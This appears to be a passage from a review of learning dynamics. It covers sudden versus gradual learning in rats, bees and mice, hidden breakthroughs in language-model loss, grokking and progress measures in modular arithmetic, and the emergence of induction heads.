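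To locate the steps, they plotted each animal's cumulative number of responses against the number of trials. The slope of this plot is the response rate, so a change in the rate appears as a bend. Their algorithm finds the bend and accepts it as a change point if the rates before and after it differ at a chosen significance level.

The shape of a group curve cannot settle the question even in principle. The standard gradual theory says that each trial adds a fixed fraction k of the strength still missing:

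change in strength = k × (maximum strength − current strength)

(The shallow network in the previous section follows the same rule.) If every animal instead learns in a single jump, and on each trial a fraction k of those that have not yet jumped do, the share that has jumped grows by k × (1 − share) per trial, which is the same equation. With k = 0.1, both theories predict that the group average will reach 65% of its final level after ten trials.

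Not all evidence from individual animals shows sudden learning. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, gave each of 23 rats one signal, such as a tone or a flashing light, which lasted 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet. The rats had 20 trials a day for 18 days. Harris counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray during the signal, subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it, and fitted a curve that could be either a gradual rise or a step. Harris excluded one rat that almost stopped responding. On average, the other 22 reached 10% of their final response rate on trial 24 and took another 129 trials to reach 90%. This rise took between 7 and 357 trials, so at least one rat's curve was close to a step.

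Harris also explained why some earlier results had looked more abrupt. Morris and Bouton had lined up rats' records at their change points before averaging them, and the average jumped right after that point. Harris found the same jump in the new data, but also in artificial records made by adding random variation to smoothly rising curves. Response counts vary a lot from trial to trial, and the algorithm tends to put change points where a low count happens to come just before a high one. Lining up the records puts these chance jumps in the same place, so the average looks like sudden learning.

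Smith and Ell checked for a related problem in experiments where people had to find a rule for sorting striped patches into two categories. They aligned each person's results at the block of six trials where that person reached 83% correct and then stayed at or above that level. By definition, everyone scored below 83% in the block just before, which could exaggerate the jump. But in simulations of learners whose true accuracy was known, this distortion was negligible for a change as large as the one in the experiments, so people really did improve from about 56% to 97% correct almost at once.

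Smith and Ell conclude that models trained by gradient descent cannot explain these jumps. This may be true of the models of human learning they tested, but it is too strong as a general claim. In a deep linear network, gradient descent produces learning curves that approach a step as the starting weights approach zero.

Part of the disagreement over whether animals learn suddenly comes from treating the start of responding and its later growth as one event. In *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2024), 33 of 144 rats began responding to a light after a single pairing with food, by a lenient criterion, though only 30% of these 33 cases were statistically significant on their own. Response rates then typically kept rising as training continued. In *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, most of the bees that responded at all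 did so after one trial, although the group curve suggested that they needed at least three. The study's memory tests were also consistent with a gradual learning model if bees differed in how fast and how much they learned.

A learner can also make a discrimination before its score reflects it. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. The experimenters occasionally ran trials without water, and early in training the mice told the tones apart better on these than on ordinary trials. The slow curve on ordinary trials therefore reflected more than learning to tell the tones apart. Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest that thirst and exploration also affected it. A test without water still depends on licking, which the mice learned when water was available.

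### Splitting up a language model's loss

A language model's loss curve averages over far more items than a learning curve for a group of rats. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that this average hides many sudden gains. One way to look for them is to plot the loss on each predicted token separately and group the tokens whose curves move together. A single token's curve can also hide sudden gains, however, because predicting that token may take several skills learned at different times. Their method, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), therefore also splits each token's curve according to how the weights were changing.

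POLCA first chooses directions in the loss landscape, each of which is a fixed way of changing many weights together. It looks for directions of high curvature, along which the slope of the loss changes fastest. In the main experiment, the researchers computed one such direction every 200 steps, at right angles to all the earlier ones, which gave 50 directions over 10,000 steps. Weights often swing back and forth along sharply curved directions without lasting gain, so the researchers discarded directions along which the average loss had risen by the end of training.

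The next step attributes the change in each token's loss between two checkpoints to these directions:

change due to a direction ≈ slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

Suppose the weights move 0.2 units in direction A and 0.1 units in direction B. If a token's loss has a slope of −3 in A and −1 in B, the movement in A lowers the loss by 0.6 and the movement in B lowers it by 0.1. For a token with slopes of 0 and −5, all of the improvement comes from B. POLCA adds a small correction for curvature. Summing these amounts over training gives each token one curve per direction. The curves add up only approximately to the token's real loss curve, because 50 directions cannot cover every movement of the weights.

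For each direction, the researchers removed the tokens whose loss had risen along it, on average almost half of them. Finally, a clustering algorithm grouped the remaining tokens by the shape of their curves, leaving out those that fit no group.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a task whose skills they already knew. They trained a small transformer to add two three-digit numbers and tracked its predictions for 5,000 answer digits from 1,250 sums. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the units add up to 13, so the model has to write 3 and carry 1 to the tens. In 903 + 526 = 1429, there is nothing to carry. Both sums have 0 and 2 in the tens column, but the correct tens digit is 3 in the first answer and 2 in the second. To carry correctly, the model therefore has to discriminate between columns whose right-hand neighbour produces a carry and columns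 whose neighbour does not.

Clustering the plain loss curves largely separated the digits by position, because the model learned the four positions at clearly different times, but it did not separate carries from other digits. The table below compares several methods by the highest share of carries in any cluster and by the percentage of clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that the sharpest bend in their curves came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. Loss change allocation is an older method that attributes changes in loss to single weights instead of directions.

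| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

With random digits, about 47% of the answers in the tens and hundreds columns involve a carry, so the 51% for plain loss is close to what a cluster unrelated to carrying would contain. POLCA searched many directions, which gave it more chances to find a good cluster, but luck cannot explain 97% when every cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens. The 97% cluster contained 74% of the carries that the algorithm had assigned to any cluster.

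The choice of directions mattered much less for finding carries, where even random directions gave a cluster with 90%, than for finding hidden breakthroughs. The measure of hidden breakthroughs records when a curve bends most sharply but sets no minimum for how sharp the bend must be, and even a gradual curve with some noise has a sharpest bend somewhere. The low figure for random directions suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. But the loss also tends to swing back and forth along high-curvature directions, so it would be useful to run a control like Harris's, applying POLCA to artificial curves that rise gradually with realistic noise and counting the breakthroughs it reports.

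The cluster also does not show which property of the sums the model responds to. Columns that overflow tend to contain large digits, so some of the model's progress could come from a rough rule about large digits. Testing the model on sums such as 9 + 0, which has a large digit but no carry, and 5 + 5, which has a carry but no large digit, would distinguish that rule from carrying. The link between direction and skill also needs a causal test, because attributing a gain to a direction is a calculation about small movements of the weights. A stronger test would be to move the trained weights back along that direction and check whether the model stops carrying but still gets the other digits right.

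### Clusters in English text

The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They computed 30 directions and discarded four along which the average loss had risen. To describe the clusters, they used a program to tag each token and the three before it with their parts of speech. They gave a cluster a simple label, such as "a token after punctuation", if one or two parts of speech accounted for at least 70% of its members at one of these positions. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

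Some clusters corresponded to recognisable constructions. One contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction produced two clusters. One consisted of appositives, phrases that rename the noun before them, like "the capital of Peru" in "Lima, the capital of Peru". The other contained phrases that look similar but have a different role, such as items in a list. When the loss on one cluster fell, the loss on the other tended to rise, though usually by less. This may be because the two constructions start alike, so a change that raises the probability the model assigns to one would lower the probability it assigns to the other. If so, the model was not yet fully separating them. Clusters of plain loss curves showed sudden changes only very early in training, and the only skill they revealed was continuing a noun that spans several tokens.

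These results are less conclusive than those for addition because nobody knew beforehand which skills to look for. The program generated labels after the clustering, and the researchers refined them by reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. Parts of speech are also broad categories, so some random groups of tokens might fit a simple label too. Comparing the clusters with random groups would show how impressive 22 out of 26 is. On the other hand, the labels cover only grammar, so they would not identify a cluster whose tokens share a topic or a type of fact.

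Kangaslahti and colleagues think their results support the idea that learning in large networks typically consists of many breakthroughs at different scales. Their experiments show that a smooth curve can contain parts that change more abruptly, but not that every smooth curve does. The gradual learner in the ten-item example has the same average as the sudden one, and many of Harris's rats improved slowly even when examined individually. Extending the test to large models will be difficult, because finding high-curvature directions takes a lot of computation and the method needs closely spaced checkpoints. Checkpoints in the addition experiment were at most 20 steps apart, whereas Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

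POLCA is also limited to dividing up changes in the loss, so it would miss anything a model learns before the loss changes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tasks where the loss barely improved for a long time and then fell abruptly. Using probes, they found that the models had learned intermediate steps of the computation before the fall. Disabling individual features representing these steps harmed task performance, which is evidence that the models relied on them.

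## Modular addition, where test accuracy rises long after training accuracy

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. Sums of 113 or more wrap around, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Small transformers learning it can make progress for thousands of steps while their test accuracy stays near chance. Researchers have followed this hidden learning with progress measures, quantities that change before the visible jump in performance and track its cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says that such measures have been demonstrated most completely in this setting.

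Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the delay in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no hint that 5 comes after 4. Its accuracy on the training equations was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other equations barely rose until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. They called this late rise grokking. Anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorized its examples. The test loss was even more misleading than the accuracy, because it got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000.

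The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a task of combining permutations, when networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each training step used all of these pairs. They inspected the trained network's weights and found that it turns numbers into angles.

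The network's first matrix places each number a on a circle at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the circle is the clock with 113 hours. With k = 14, adding 1 moves the hand 14 places, or about 44.6 degrees. In both cases, adding 113 brings the hand back to where it started, as addition modulo 113 requires. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine.

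To add two numbers, the attention heads and the feed-forward layer combine their angles using the identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last matrix then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed, so the matrix can hold them as weights. The score is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

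### Telling the right answer from 112 wrong ones

A single frequency separates the answers very poorly. With k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 puts the hand 8 × 14 = 112 places round the circle, one place short of a full turn. Its score is cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, only 0.0015 below that of the right answer. Changing the frequency does not help because 113 is prime, so every frequency has two wrong answers that land one place from the right one.

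But different frequencies have different near misses. The network studied most closely used five frequencies and added up their waves. If all five had equal weight, the scores would be as follows:

| Frequency k | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
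| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With five waves, the right answer's closest rivals are the candidates off by 16 in either direction, and the gap between its score and theirs is 2.41, up from 0.0015 with one wave. The network makes each candidate's probability proportional to e raised to its score, so the gap has to be ln(100) ≈ 4.6 for the right answer to be 100 times as probable as its nearest rival. A single wave would need to be about 3,000 times larger to produce that gap, whereas five waves would each need to be only 1.9 times larger. Larger waves require larger weights, which the training method penalized.

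The weights fit this description closely. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, account for nearly all of the matrix that maps neurons to answers, and a weighted sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. In causal tests, Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%, so they had contributed only noise. When the ten directions were removed from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

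Other runs settled on different frequencies, often only three or four, but every network that generalized with this training method used some version of the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on pictures of sums also grokked and used the same identities, so the algorithm is not limited to networks that output symbols.

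### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to measure, in two ways, how far the algorithm had developed at earlier checkpoints.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the network's scores except a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. It falls when those waves alone are enough to identify the right answer. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low when the network has memorized the pairs, because memorization doesn't depend on those few frequencies. It rises if the network comes to rely on the waves even for pairs it had memorized.

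The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 steps, the waves that separate the right answer from the wrong ones grew, and the network increasingly depended on them for the training pairs, but neither training nor test accuracy reflected these changes. Test accuracy stayed low because the network's scores also contained leftovers from memorization, which don't help identify the right answer for new pairs. Deleting these leftovers by hand improved accuracy during this period. As with Spence's chimpanzees, performance jumped once a steadily growing influence outweighed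 a competing one.

Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms well before grokking. This is slightly too strong. Restricted loss bends at the start of cleanup and keeps falling afterwards, so the circuit was still improving when test accuracy rose. The phase timings also come from a single run. Runs with four other seeds also finished memorizing at about step 1,400, but went through the later phases at different times.

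*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further and suggests that grokking only sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The researchers trained simple networks without attention on modular addition with many wrong labels, and these networks scored 0.40% on the task. They then read the angles off the weights and used them to build idealized networks, which scored 95.8%. Some of that accuracy comes from the researchers' knowledge of how the angles should combine. As with a probe, the result does not show that the original networks used the information.

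### Why generalization comes so late

One explanation rests on weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Nanda and colleagues used a setting that shrinks weights by 0.1% per step, so a weight halves in about 700 steps if the slope of the loss doesn't maintain it. A network that memorizes has to store something for every training pair, so it needs larger weights as the data grows, while the waves need the same weights for any number of pairs. With enough data, the waves reach the same training loss with smaller weights, and weight decay slowly shifts the network toward them. Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed this account in 2023. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it correctly predicted two new effects, "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalize after further training on a smaller data set,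 and "semi-grokking", in which the late rise in test accuracy stops partway.

The account fits much of what Nanda and colleagues observed. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalized immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 steps. Without weight decay, their networks never grokked and excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay.

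In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark emphasize the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data almost regardless of how large they are, but it does well on test data only when their size is within a limited range. If the weights start above that range, the network fits the training set quickly and generalizes only after they shrink into it. Using this idea, the researchers produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic.

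Grokking does not generally require weight decay or shrinking weights. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while the size of its weights increased.

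Kumar and colleagues explain the delay as a change between two ways of learning. In lazy learning, the weights move so little that the output is almost a linear function of the change:

output(w) ≈ output(w₀) + slope at w₀ × (w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the starting weights. In lazy learning, the network fits the training data with whatever features its random start provided. In rich learning, the weights move far enough to create new features, such as waves at a few useful frequencies. On this account, a network groks if its starting features suit the task badly, it begins in the lazy regime, and it has enough data to generalize eventually but not so much that test loss follows training loss.

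Multiplying a network's output by a large number makes learning lazier, because tiny changes in the weights can then fit the training data. To test the role of laziness in grokking, Kumar and colleagues changed only the output scale of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, keeping the weight decay. At a low scale the delay disappeared. The same adjustment removed grokking on images of handwritten digits, with the size of the starting weights unchanged. This is good evidence that laziness controls the delay, and it would explain why *Omnigrok* found that the size of the weights matters, since large starting weights also make a network lazy. It also agrees with the theory of deep linear networks, where learning in stages requires small starting weights. *Position* (2025) uses a family of such layered linear models to argue that grokking is simply what happens when a network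 starts at a bad scale.

The two explanations are compatible if weight decay can push a network out of the lazy regime, as Kumar and colleagues suggest. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training mathematically along these lines. In this analysis, the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then its weights drift slowly towards the rich one while still fitting the training data.

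Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, examined that drift by briefly changing the weight decay during training. Their main task was to decide whether two numbers are both odd or both even. In one run, the network fitted its training data by step 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about step 9,600. Changes before about step 5,000 did not consistently speed up or delay generalization. After that, stronger weight decay made generalization happen earlier and weaker weight decay made it happen later, even though test accuracy was still at chance. Weight decay therefore seems to control the timing only in the later part of the delay. The total size of the weights stayed within about 4% throughout the plateau, so it does not explain this change in the effect of weight decay.

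Probably none of these accounts covers every case. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalization even in linear regression, which has no circuits and cannot learn new features.

### Looking for grokking in language models

A language model usually sees most of its training text only once, so it has no fixed set of examples to memorize over thousands of passes. Researchers looking for grokking in pretraining have therefore had to find substitutes for the training and test accuracy curves that Power and colleagues compared.

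*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers counted a training text as memorized once its loss became and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and science. When they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions rose only after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the lag was longer for texts that the model learned later. They found no single moment when the whole model grokked.

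Those rises are sharp partly because Li and colleagues grouped questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy had to rise at about that point. Harris found the same kind of distortion when rats' records were aligned at their change points. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fine-tuning also leaves open whether the improvements come from pretraining alone.

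Li and colleagues also tracked which of the model's components, called experts, processed each text. As benchmark scores rose, different texts took more similar routes through the experts, with correlations stronger than −0.9. However, these correlations use fewer than ten checkpoints, and with so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

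Muckatira and colleagues stayed closer to the original design. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on minimal pairs such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They split the pairs by whether the key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical contrasts, accuracy took 100 to 900 steps longer to reach 80% on the pairs whose phrase did not appear. Splitting the same pairs at random did not reproduce this lag. A sixth contrast that met the selection criteria showed no lag.

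Memorization followed by generalization would produce such a lag, but so would a difference in word frequency. Phrases that appear in a sample of web text tend to consist of common words, which a model learns early, and the random divisions do not control for this. The researchers also counted a phrase as present if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if only after the model had passed 80%. The lag is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of steps in the original experiment. The results show that language models master some examples of a rule before others, but not that they first memorize and then switch to a general method.

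### Progress measures found in advance

Computing restricted loss requires knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network, so they could not have plotted the curve during training. They mention a version that removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the highest loss. This doesn't require a finished network, but it still requires knowing that the network will use waves to add. They also say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

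Researchers have defined at least one measure of progress before working out the network's algorithm. In 2022, Boaz Barak and colleagues studied sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few particular bits of a long string contain an odd number of ones. They proved that training would amplify a certain pattern and used that pattern to define their measure. They could derive the measure from the mathematics of the task, which is rarely possible for the tasks language models perform.

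Other researchers have tried to track progress without relying on knowledge of the task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures that reveal hidden progress on several arithmetic tasks without analyzing how the network solves them, though they reveal less about what the network is learning. *ILDR* (2026) examines how cleanly the network's internal activity separates the classes. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, examines the shape of the loss landscape around the current weights.

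A measure can change before test accuracy does without predicting grokking. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) examined a measure of how many neurons share the same frequency, which usually rose before test accuracy did. But training accuracy reached 99% before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, with a longer lead on average, and it can rise through memorization alone, so an early rise isn't evidence that the general algorithm is forming. A useful measure should also rise earlier in runs that grok earlier, but the correlation between the two times was only 0.18. Sivasankar withdrew an earlier claim that the measure predicts when the circuit forms.

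The same experiments show how much a measure can depend on knowing the task's structure in advance. On multiplication modulo 97, the measure reached its threshold before grokking in all 20 runs when Sivasankar listed the answers in an order that turns multiplication into addition, but in only 3 when the answers were in their usual order. Even a measure suited to the task may give little warning. When Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to their odd-or-even task, the restricted loss plateaued for thousands of steps and began to fall only about 50 steps before the test loss.

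Some methods predict the timing of grokking without examining the network's internals. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), theorists can calculate the time to grokking in some simple models from the amount of data, the strength of the regularization and the geometry of the problem. For real networks, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fits a formula to some runs on addition modulo 97 and tests it on others with different settings, architectures and moduli. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) predicts the network size at which the delay first appears by comparing how long memorizing and generalizing take. All of these predictions concern tasks that researchers already know a network can grok, so they do not show whether more training will help a network that has fitted its training data but fails on everything else.

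## Copying repeated text and the attention patterns behind it

When a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and "Mr" appears again, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. Language models learn to make such guesses from ordinary text, and researchers can recognise the attention patterns responsible at any checkpoint. The ability appears at the same time as a fall in the training loss, unlike the delayed improvement seen in grokking.

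### Finding the earlier match

Take the sequence "red cup blue hat green pen blue". Copying means continuing it with "hat", which followed "blue" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers can do this. A previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token with these records:

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Does the record match the current token, "blue"? |
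|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
| 2 | cup | red | no |
| 3 | blue | cup | no |
| 4 | hat | blue | yes |
| 5 | green | hat | no |
| 6 | pen | green | no |
| 7 (current) | blue | pen | no |

The induction head attends to position 4 and raises the probability of the token there, "hat". It must distinguish position 4 from all the others, including position 3, which holds "blue". If it attended to position 3, it would copy "blue" instead. A single layer isn't enough, because a head scores a position using only what that position and the current one contain. In the first layer, position 4 contains "hat" and no information about the "blue" before it.

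Longer texts require sharper discrimination between positions. A head's attention weights add up to 1, and the weight on each position is proportional to e raised to that position's score. To put 90% of its attention on one position out of 100, the head has to score that position ln(9 × 99) ≈ 6.8 higher than the rest. With 2,000 positions, the gap has to be about 9.8.

The usual test presents a list of random tokens twice in a row, so that memorized word pairs don't help. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. A perfect score is 1. According to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a random head would score about 0.01, while the best heads in eight small public models scored between 0.87 and 0.98. The right position is always the same distance back, however, so a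 head that always attended 49 tokens back would get a perfect score on a repeated list of 50 tokens. Varying the distance removes this confound.

Another measure compares attention to the right position with attention to a wrong one. In the experiments of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), each prompt contained two of five possible labels, and the network had to give the one that belonged to the current item. It first learned to pick one of the two at random, which made it right 50% of the time, up from 20% for guessing among all five. At that stage it already distinguished labels in the prompt from labels outside it. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%. At the same time, heads in the second layer began to attend more to the correct label than to the incorrect one.

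### The bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, the loss curve had a small bump between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in this window, as did most of what the researchers called in-context learning. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In small and large models alike, this difference rose from below 0.15 before the window to about 0.4 after it, then stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on.

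The researchers also looked at single tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter book. During the bump, one model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This new error is good evidence of copying, since a general improvement in the model's English would not cause it.

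The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning varied in strength:

| Evidence | Type | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same window | Coincidence in time | Models of all sizes with at least two layers |
| Making induction heads easier to form brings in-context learning forward | Intervention on the architecture | Mainly small models |
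| Disabling induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal test | Small models only |
| Some induction heads also match translations or abstract patterns | Examples | A model with 13 billion parameters |

The coincidence in time is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because nearly all of them saw the same tokens in the same order. A more convincing result comes from changing the architecture. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix information about the previous token into its description of a position, so a single layer could do what otherwise requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models, which had previously acquired little in-context learning, then acquired much more, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

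In small models without feed-forward networks, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models and described their evidence for those models as correlational. They still proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models.

Disabling a single head in ordinary models gives mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* found that disabling the strongest induction head harmed copying more than disabling random heads did in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the feed-forward network in the same layer did about as much damage or more. Large models also have spare induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

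### Copying and learning from examples

The measure of in-context learning mainly reflected copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) trained a billion-parameter model while ignoring its loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text. This excluded 32% of the tokens from the loss and removed most of the incentive to copy. At step 5,000, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13% of the time, compared with 94% for an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random left accuracy at 94%, so computing the loss on fewer tokens alone doesn't explain the difference.

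The model still learned from examples when the answer was not in the prompt. One such task is to continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". On 34 tasks of this type, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, where a model can copy it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those cases, the model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and both began to improve at similar times.

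The sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues had measured did not occur in the model trained to copy less. It also disappeared in the ordinary model when Şahin and colleagues computed the measure only on tokens that copying could not predict. The rise is therefore a poor guide to when a model learns to use examples in general. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise found that learning from examples is driven by a set of heads largely different from the induction heads, usually in slightly later layers. Induction heads may still contribute, since the altered training reduced copying without eliminating it.

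### Ten runs at each size

Baherwani and colleagues determined when copying emerged in their 50 Pythia runs, which used models of 14 to 410 million parameters. Their prompt was a string of numbers ending in 8 and 9, followed by the same string without the final 9. To copy correctly, the model had to give 9 as its most probable next token.

The researchers used binary search to find the first checkpoint where the model succeeded, which takes only about eight tests for 154 checkpoints. They tested the final checkpoint first and, if the model succeeded, tested one near the middle of training, then kept halving the range. They took the midpoint between the first success and the checkpoint before it as the emergence point. The method assumes that a model never loses the capability after gaining it, which the researchers say they confirmed. But a model that learned to copy and forgot by the end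 of training would count as never having learned. This could well happen in small models, since Howe saw the attention pattern behind copying weaken late in training in the 70-million-parameter model.

Larger models succeeded more often and learned earlier on average. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between two neighbouring checkpoints. The choice of criterion cannot have produced this jump, because probability is a continuous measure. The checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, though, so the rise may have been gradual on a finer scale. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion article, notes that models of the same size reached similar losses despite their different abilities, so one could not have told from the loss which runs could copy.

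A single prompt is a narrow test. Counting would also give the answer, 9 after 8, although the low probability earlier in training suggests that counting alone was not enough. When the researchers tried other copying prompts, the same model often learned to complete them at different times. In one analysis, only seven of the ten runs at 410 million parameters could complete every prompt. All ten had succeeded on the original prompt, so success on that prompt does not show that a model can copy in general.

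The variation seems to conflict with a study that found the arrival of induction heads highly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

steps = e^13.26 / (batch size^0.37 × context length^0.62)

Batch size is the number of sequences in each training step, and context length is the number of tokens in each sequence. For Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps. Model size made no significant difference, and repeating six configurations with three seeds each gave similar times.

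The two studies used different criteria. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best head's prefix-matching score began to climb, while Baherwani and colleagues required the model to answer a fairly demanding prompt correctly. Even small models succeeded early on an easier prompt, which asked them to complete "atten" with "tion" after the same sequence had appeared earlier. Probably all the runs formed induction heads early, and the seed mattered more for whatever else the harder prompt required.

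Aoyama and colleagues also examined which property of the text leads a model to form induction heads. They generated artificial text and varied how often tokens recurred and how reliably the same token followed. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, an earlier match was a poor guide to what came next, and no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. When it followed 30% of the time, induction heads formed even if only one token in ten was a recurrence.

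### What a seed changes

Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the additional models, changed both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches between runs. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the starting weights, but these runs can't separate the two causes.

An experiment by Şahin and colleagues suggests that starting weights make some heads slightly better suited to becoming induction heads. They took the output, at training step 5,000, of a layer that contained previous-token heads and fed it into the later layers of the same model as they were before training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were also among the five strongest at the end of training. The effect was small, and the experiment used only one set of starting weights.

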